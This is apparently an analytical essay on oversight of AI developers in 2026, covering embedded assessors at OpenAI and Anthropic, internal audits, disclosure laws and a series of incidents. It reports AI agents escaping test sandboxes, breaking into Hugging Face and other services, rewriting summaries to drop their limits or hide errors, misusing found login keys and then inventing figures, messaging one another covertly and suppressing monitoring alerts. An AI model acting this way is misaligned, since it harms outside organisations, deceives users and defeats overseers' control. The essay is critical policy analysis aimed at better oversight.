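Assessors keep control of their conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how redactions affect its findings. Transluce can do the same, but it cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, such as the main model in the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce found similar behaviour in that model's successor, the board's committee would get the result but the public would not.

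Mother Jones concludes that no truly independent investigation would give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. Zvi calls the four organisations good choices and the work worth doing, but he agrees that the terms fall far short of Altman's pledge. He also says that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main job of an audit. OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It intends to give Transluce about eight more weeks in early 2027, along with information on how test results influence release decisions, which would bring Transluce closer to auditing the organisation.

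### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic had gone further on the same pledge a month earlier. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what was redacted.

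| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Close to that of the risk assessment teams |
| **Contact with staff** | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague |
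| **Publication** | Own conclusions, with redaction of confidential evidence | Nothing on models used only internally | No veto, and redactions only in agreed categories |

These terms came from negotiation. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication. A reviewer with a strong reputation can evidently get better terms than a company first offers when that company has just made a public promise.

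Anthropic's other reviewers have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic has designed an intermediate level at which a reviewer sees more and can publish without approval. Having different levels makes sense if reviewers can earn higher ones, but the public should give a report from SecureBio less weight than one from METR.

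Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists what Anthropic looks for in an embedded assessor, including no shareholdings and no financial or operational dependence on the company. METR meets the financial condition fairly well. Individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies fund it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

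Faculty, another planned evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to call Faculty financially independent, whatever the quality of its work.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established process, whereas six people with an employee's access will get so many documents that much of the material will go unread. In the earlier illustration,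 reviewers could see 30% of the relevant places. Full access raises that figure only if the reviewers have time to look. Unlike a bank, Anthropic also chose its outside reviewer, METR.

### When outside testing causes a breach

Outside testing can also cause harm. The Hugging Face breach led Anthropic, Meta and Google to admit that their own models had escaped from tests, part of what ITPro calls "a wave of admissions". Irregular, a contractor that measures models' offensive cyber abilities, had a role at more than one company.

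A contractor adds specialist knowledge, but also another organisation that has to keep the test isolated. The developer's staff may assume that the contractor has checked the isolation, while the contractor assumes that the developer is watching the model. Sagan worried that guards relax when others are on duty. Here the two groups also work for different employers and may not see the same alarms.

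Sharing a contractor also links the developers' risks. Suppose each of three companies has a 5% chance in a given year that a fault in a contractor's set-up lets a model escape. With three separate contractors and independent faults, the chance that all three companies suffer one is about 0.01% (0.05³). If all three use one contractor and the fault is in its common set-up, the chance is 5%. But a shared contractor that finds the fault at one company can correct it for the others, provided its confidentiality agreements allow it to warn them.

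Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations after the breaches. That was prudent if it could not yet trust that the test environments were isolated, since another test might have harmed another outsider. But during such a halt, a company relies more on its own staff to judge how dangerous its models are, and OpenAI had left its research model unmonitored because its staff underestimated that danger. Developers could reduce the need for a complete halt by making contractors prove before each test that the environment is isolated, and by naming in the contract one person at each organisation who must stop the test after an alarm.

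### Auditors on the company's payroll

Internal auditors have two advantages over outsiders. They work in the company all year, and they are supposed to have unrestricted access to its information. Internal audit has been a discipline since the 1930s and is standard in banks and listed companies.

Gomez and colleagues describe what such a unit at an AI developer could examine. They compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance by how quickly the findings go out of date, how much the audit costs, and how much it disrupts launches.

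| Audit | Examples of what it covers | Findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, filters, refusals | Quickly | High | High |
| Systems | Access controls, monitoring, incident response | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Release decisions, escalation, board oversight | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | How technical risk reaches the people who decide | Slowly | High | Medium |

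The July breach suggests that developers should not start with model audits just because outsiders already test models. Systems auditors could have checked whether anyone monitored agents during cyber tests, and governance auditors could have checked who had to approve a restart after a security incident. Both kinds of audit rely less on scarce AI safety specialists than model audits do, since people trained in ordinary security and governance audits can do much of the work.

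Gomez and colleagues may be too optimistic about how long a governance audit stays valid. They reason that decision-making structures don't change often, but OpenAI changed its head of safety, reorganised its safety teams and began rewriting its release policy within about two months in 2026. An auditor's description of who makes which decisions could have been out of date before the board read it.

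A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two under an internal chief audit executive. Employees can see the most sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm looks more independent but raises more security problems. Gomez and colleagues favour the combination, in which the chief audit executive brings in specialists and gives them only the access they need. The company could also have the specialists read sensitive files in a secure room, or limit how long they have access and how much they can retrieve.

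The timing of audits matters because developers work so fast. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days, so an auditor who came once a year would miss the preparations for most of them. Quarterly audits, rapid reviews after an event and continuous checks on records would keep up better but interrupt developers more. A sensible board might audit governance yearly, with an extra review after any reorganisation, and check monitoring systems continuously.

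The auditors also need more than policies and organisation charts. Gomez and colleagues distinguish these from three other kinds of evidence: procedures and internal reports, interviews and incident records, and technical evidence such as logs and code. An auditor who sees only policies and procedures could produce the paper assurance that Power warned about. To find out whether staff had followed a procedure under pressure, an auditor would need at least incident records and interviews.

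### Audit laws and pledges

The best reason to make audits compulsory is that a developer can stop inviting an outside reviewer at any time. Illinois has created audit duties for developers. A legal duty removes the option of having no audit, which weakens the incentive that worried Wijk and colleagues. It does less if the developer can still choose a lenient auditor or exclude important decisions from the audit.

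California has chosen to have a registry of auditors, which can help boards find auditors and help the state track who does this work. But a registry cannot make up for poor access, because a registered auditor who sees only summaries is no better placed than anyone else who sees only summaries.

Commitment 8 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make a person or unit responsible for assessing whether they manage systemic risk adequately. That person or unit must report to the board or its equivalent. The code allows either the company's own staff or an outside firm to do the work, so a developer can comply without an external auditor. The rule is still useful because directors who receive a bad assessment can't later claim that nobody told them.

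President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as support for its commitment under the accord to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. Zvi finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI cited the accord and not Altman's earlier, stronger promise. A company that has made two pledges can ask the public to judge it by the weaker one.

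Some critics quoted by Tom's Hardware think that private auditors will have the same conflicts of interest as accountants, and that only state regulation will work. Regulation could remove much of the conflict without civil servants doing all the auditing. For example, a regulator could assign the auditors, charge every developer a fee to pay them, and set the minimum access they must be given. The auditors would then have less to lose from a critical report. They would still need to recruit people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the developers or hope to.

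### Finding out what reviewers miss

If outside reviewers can make up for weakness inside, we would expect them to find serious faults that the company's own staff missed, and the company to correct those faults before they cause harm. METR's gpt-oss recommendations are a modest example. In a stronger example, an assessor would discover that managers had broken the release policy and publish the finding over their objections, leading the board to delay a model.

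The assessors' first reports will help answer this question, especially if they list every request for access that a developer refused. So will comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, whose assessors work under narrower terms. If METR's team at Anthropic finds important problems through informal conversations, internal messages or records it had not known to ask for, OpenAI's assessors are probably missing similar ones. If nearly all the team's findings come from models, tests and transcripts that OpenAI's assessors can also see, full employee access matters less than critics think.

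A review that finds no problems is harder to interpret, because the company may be safe or the reviewer may have missed the danger. Developers could estimate how many faults reviewers have missed by using a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not caught. Two teams examine the same systems without sharing results. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are harder for everyone to find, as the 27 student programs showed.

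A company could also plant known faults, such as a missing approval or an alert closed without investigation, and count how many its reviewers report. OpenAI and METR have already stress-tested monitoring, and the same approach would work for release decisions and incident files. The board's committee should plant the faults, since managers who expect an audit would have a reason to choose easy ones.

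## Do incidents lead to repairs that last?

A developer learns things from an incident that its tests and audits had not revealed, so it should be safer afterwards. For that to happen, staff have to detect the incident, judge how serious it is, contain it, investigate the cause, and tell the people affected and the public. They then have to change the tests, release rules and audit plans. At OpenAI in 2026, something went wrong at each of these steps.

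| Step | How it can stop | Example from OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No monitor covers the work | No alarm went off while agents were breaking into Hugging Face |
| Grading | Staff mistake the event for a normal one | On-call staff let a test continue on 27 June |
| Containment | A copy of the model keeps running | On 29 July staff found a version they had missed |
| Investigation | Staff study the software but not the agents | Responders repaired a service in early July, and the tests resumed |
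| Disclosure | The event fits no category that requires it | The company kept quiet about a German wiki |
| Change | The repair does not work when staff need it | An automatic stop did not happen on 20 September |

### How long others waited to hear

The delays in 2026 ranged from less than a day to almost a year.

| Case | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When it told those affected | When the public heard |
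|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | 16 September 2026 |
| Agents share files over the public internet | April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 16 September |
| Agents fill a German wiki | Spring 2026 | Weeks before September | Unclear | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| Agents take over a shared service | 26 June | 5 July | 6 July (the service's developer) | 26 August at the latest |
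| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| An agent questions an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Unclear | 25 September |

OpenAI quickly told those affected once it recognised a break-in or a software flaw. It contacted Hugging Face the day it made the connection, and the developer of the shared service one day after finding the takeover. Security staff have reported such problems for decades, so they know whom to contact and don't need to debate whether to. They had no comparable practice for reporting a model that misbehaved without breaking into anything.

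Part of the wait of almost a year may have been a delay in noticing the behaviour, not in disclosing it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases it published that day as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but the earliest case dates from October 2025. If both statements are accurate, staff took more than four months to notice what the model had done. A rule requiring prompt publication would not shorten that delay.

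The number of organisations known to be affected also grew. In July, OpenAI announced the breach of Hugging Face. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) added four unnamed services. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That figure comes from a broader review, so it isn't an updated count for the July breach. It suggests that many organisations learned of the activity only because OpenAI went back and looked.

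The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, reported similar incidents months after they happened.

### The German wiki and RubyGems

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. People had edited it about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts and reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public.

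OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said it had stayed silent because the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

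The first reason may be correct as a matter of definition. Many wikis let anyone post, so an agent can fill one with messages without breaking into anything. But the site's operator still had thousands of unwanted posts, and OpenAI's agents were acting outside the company's control. A grading system built to spot break-ins will give a low grade to an agent that does something forbidden without breaking in.

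The second reason is more worrying, because if OpenAI doesn't report behaviour that resembles an earlier case, outsiders can't see that the behaviour has come back. The wiki posts date from the spring, before the repairs of July and August, so they do not show that those repairs failed. But if a similar case had occurred in October and OpenAI had left it out for the same reason, outsiders would not have seen that the repairs had failed.

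An event's grade also determines who examines it, inside and outside the company. After responders opened a security incident on 5 July, repairs and a notice to the service's developer followed by the next day. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, so an event with a lower grade may be left out of them. Outside reviewers may not see it either. METR's investigators were at OpenAI in August, but their agreed review period began on 26 June and so excluded events from the spring.

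OpenAI's initial silence about the intrusion into RubyGems is harder to explain by grading. RubyGems is a public repository of code packages for the Ruby language. A person or agent controlling a package there could affect everybody who installs it, although that does not mean OpenAI's agents altered any. According to The Business Times, OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion only after third parties had reported it publicly. An intrusion is a security incident by any ordinary definition, so the reasons OpenAI gave for the wiki would not justify silence here. The company may still have been investigating, or it may not have known.

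### The disclosure framework of 16 September

OpenAI promised new reporting rules when it confirmed the wiki case, and published them eleven days later. Until then, it had often held findings until it could report several together, or included them in the documents that accompany a new model. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company describing its own record as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

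Any employee can now flag a possible case of misalignment. The safety and alignment teams investigate what happened, what they still don't know, and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Senior people in those teams decide whether to publish. They place each case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

- OpenAI aims to publish a case that needs little further work within six business days.
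- It aims to publish a case that needs a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- It sets no fixed timetable for a complex case, such as one in which it may have to notify another organisation.

OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have been on the third track, so the most serious cases have no deadline. OpenAI has good reason to take longer over these cases, since an early announcement could alert attackers to an unrepaired flaw. But it could promise a short first notice by a fixed date and a full account later.

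The first six reports cover these cases:

- An unreleased model changed the summaries it used to continue its own work, adding instructions to ignore its normal limits. OpenAI found 27 instances.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, altered summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour.
- A model asked for a company's earnings figures used login keys it had found exposed online. When that didn't work, it made the figures up.
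- A model worked out an answer about the sizes of lakes, and the user asked for a source. The model uploaded a file to the internet and cited it without telling the user where it came from.
- Models used a software repository to leave messages for one another.
- Agents with instructions to use only local files shared them through a public website.

These admissions are useful, and some concern behaviour that outsiders could never have discovered. The first also shows that OpenAI can publish quickly, because The Indian Express reports that the company observed the behaviour in August. The model involved was an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI says the released version did not behave this way.

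OpenAI warns that the reports are individual examples, do not cover every known case, and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Readers can't tell whether 27 altered summaries came from a thousand tasks or ten million. To judge whether a repair worked, they would need the rate before and after it.

### The repairs promised after July

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said it would add rules for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident plan. Some of these rules address the mistakes staff made before the breach.

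One is a list of severity triggers, which are behaviours that staff must escalate, with the response each requires. The planned list includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which the responders of 27 June had found. With such a list, they could not have relied on their own judgement about whether to escalate, and someone more senior would have heard about it.

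OpenAI also promised to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify those affected and approve a restart. This is the repair most relevant to the resumption of cyber tests on 7 July, because the company never said who had agreed to it. OpenAI promised to name the teams that must take part in a response, but it had not published which people or posts would hold each power.

A third repair sets time limits. OpenAI's monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. Staff who receive the most serious alerts have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. The requirement covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

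If the 30-minute rule had covered the alarm on 19 July, it would have led to a pause more than two hours before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

OpenAI was developing tools to find and stop tests across the company by type of agent or task. Staff had needed such tools in July, when they spent several days searching for versions of the research model. For training, OpenAI planned separate thresholds for stopping a run immediately, correcting a problem during the run, and correcting it before the next run.

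The technical report lists most of these repairs under "Changes made", but it often describes them as things OpenAI "is developing" or that a protocol "will" do. So in late August, the company had a 30-minute rule for people but was still building some of the systems needed to carry out their decisions.

### The August pause and the failure of 20 September

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company says it "did not halt all research", and work on existing products continued. After the July breach, it had also suspended research tasks in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it reopened them one at a time. In mid-August, many tasks involving Astra were still waiting to be moved to more secure environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment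 work in the move.

This restart was much more careful than the one in July, which required only two days of repairs to one service. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The company said the work had caused significant costs and delays, and a company that only wanted to look careful would probably have chosen something cheaper.

Anthropic also paused some of its training environments after its own models escaped from tests. A pause at either company is a repair only if the environment has changed by the time work resumes.

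On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, an agent in training reached the internet. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the agent had been trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. Monitoring detected the access quickly, but the run continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic stop staff expected did not happen and they were confused about what to do.

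The 30-minute rule almost certainly covered this run, so the staff took about five times as long as it allowed. They had the alarm, the rule and a reviewer, but they believed the system would act for them.

### The second pause

OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. It added network blocks and had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Researchers gave the agents code and hints, which made their task easier than it would be for a model acting alone.

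OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate that should have been impossible. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the tests revealed no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing. That does not rule out a difficult route that the monitors would miss.

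One of the faults was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the cause in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they had not released a new version, so users remained exposed. Similarly, OpenAI's staff had counted on its automatic stop, which was not working in the run where they needed it.

OpenAI publicly disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this.

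The Control Room, which OpenAI described on 18 November, addresses September's slow shutdown more directly than another alarm would, but a person may still have to decide to use it.

### Failed repairs or faster detection

One could argue that the repairs failed. OpenAI spent weeks tightening its research environments, and an agent still reached the internet about a month later. When the company then tested its containment seriously, it found more ways out. Exame reports that OpenAI admitted future models may find others.

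The opposing view is that no company can close every gap in advance, so companies can only fairly be judged on how quickly their staff notice and stop an escape. The comparison below starts with the first internet access after the July repairs.

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to alarm | About 11½ days | Up to 15 minutes |
| From alarm to the start of the shutdown | About 5½ hours | About 2½ hours |
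| Known effect outside OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face and used other services | An agent questioned a chatbot |

Detection was more than a thousand times faster in September, but the response was only about twice as fast. Both readings are therefore partly right, because OpenAI had greatly improved the automated part of the process but made much less progress on the part where people decide to stop.

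OpenAI's quick detection of the escapes it knows about is weak evidence that it detects escapes reliably. The September figure describes one incident, and the comparison leaves out any incident that the monitors missed. Missed incidents are a real possibility, given the weakness that METR and Redwood found. California's complaint also refers to a report by OpenAI in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts.

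The pessimistic reading also has a weakness, because the August repairs lasted 33 days, whereas agents found another way out less than two days after the early July repair. Some of that improvement may have occurred because work was on hold, since agents that aren't running can't escape. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much came from better repairs without knowing how many hours the agents worked in each period.

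### What the law requires companies to report

A legal duty could make the disclosure of incidents depend less on how a company grades them itself. California, New York and the European Union have each created such a duty for developers of the most capable models.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | To developers that signed the code |
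| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| **Report goes to** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state | The European AI Office |

The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They send a first report by the deadline and more complete ones later, an arrangement that OpenAI's third track lacks. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

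The reporting deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told the public one day after it linked its agents to the attack, sooner than any of the three laws or codes would have required. The longer delay came before that, while OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident does not help it learn sooner, and might give managers a reason not to ask whether one has happened.

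The definitions matter more than the deadlines, since a wider definition could have brought the wiki case to light and a shorter deadline would not have. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The breach injured nobody, and whether it meets the rest of that definition is open to dispute. The Next Web notes that the wiki case does not fit cleanly into either of the European categories that might apply, security breaches and serious harm.

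California's law also requires developers to inform the state, but not the organisation whose systems a model has entered. The owner of a small website may therefore depend on the developer choosing to tell them what happened, even when regulators already know. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, and it hopes its framework will be a first step towards industry standards. Those standards would be more useful if they covered notifying the people affected and repeated cases of a known behaviour.

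### How long a repair has to hold

A few months without an escape would be weaker evidence of a successful repair than it might seem. Suppose, for illustration, that escapes happen at random and that the August repairs allowed one every 33 days on average. Even if the October repairs changed nothing, there would be about a 16% chance of no escape in the 61 days from 1 October to 1 December. The chance would fall to 5% only after 99 days, in early January 2027. If agents worked fewer hours than before, OpenAI would have to wait longer to reach that level.

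OpenAI could learn about its weakest step much sooner by running unannounced drills. Someone outside the research teams would trigger a realistic alarm during a real training run, then record how long the staff on duty took to stop the run. Twenty drills would show whether September's confusion was a one-off. The company could publish the typical and longest times, and have METR check the records.

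The drills should continue through the weeks before a major launch, when stopping a run is most disruptive. If staff still stop the work within 30 minutes then, and unauthorised behaviour per hour of agent work stays below its rate before the repairs, the optimists are right. If response times lengthen as a launch approaches, or the same behaviour recurs but is graded as less severe, OpenAI has repaired its alarms but not how its staff respond to them.
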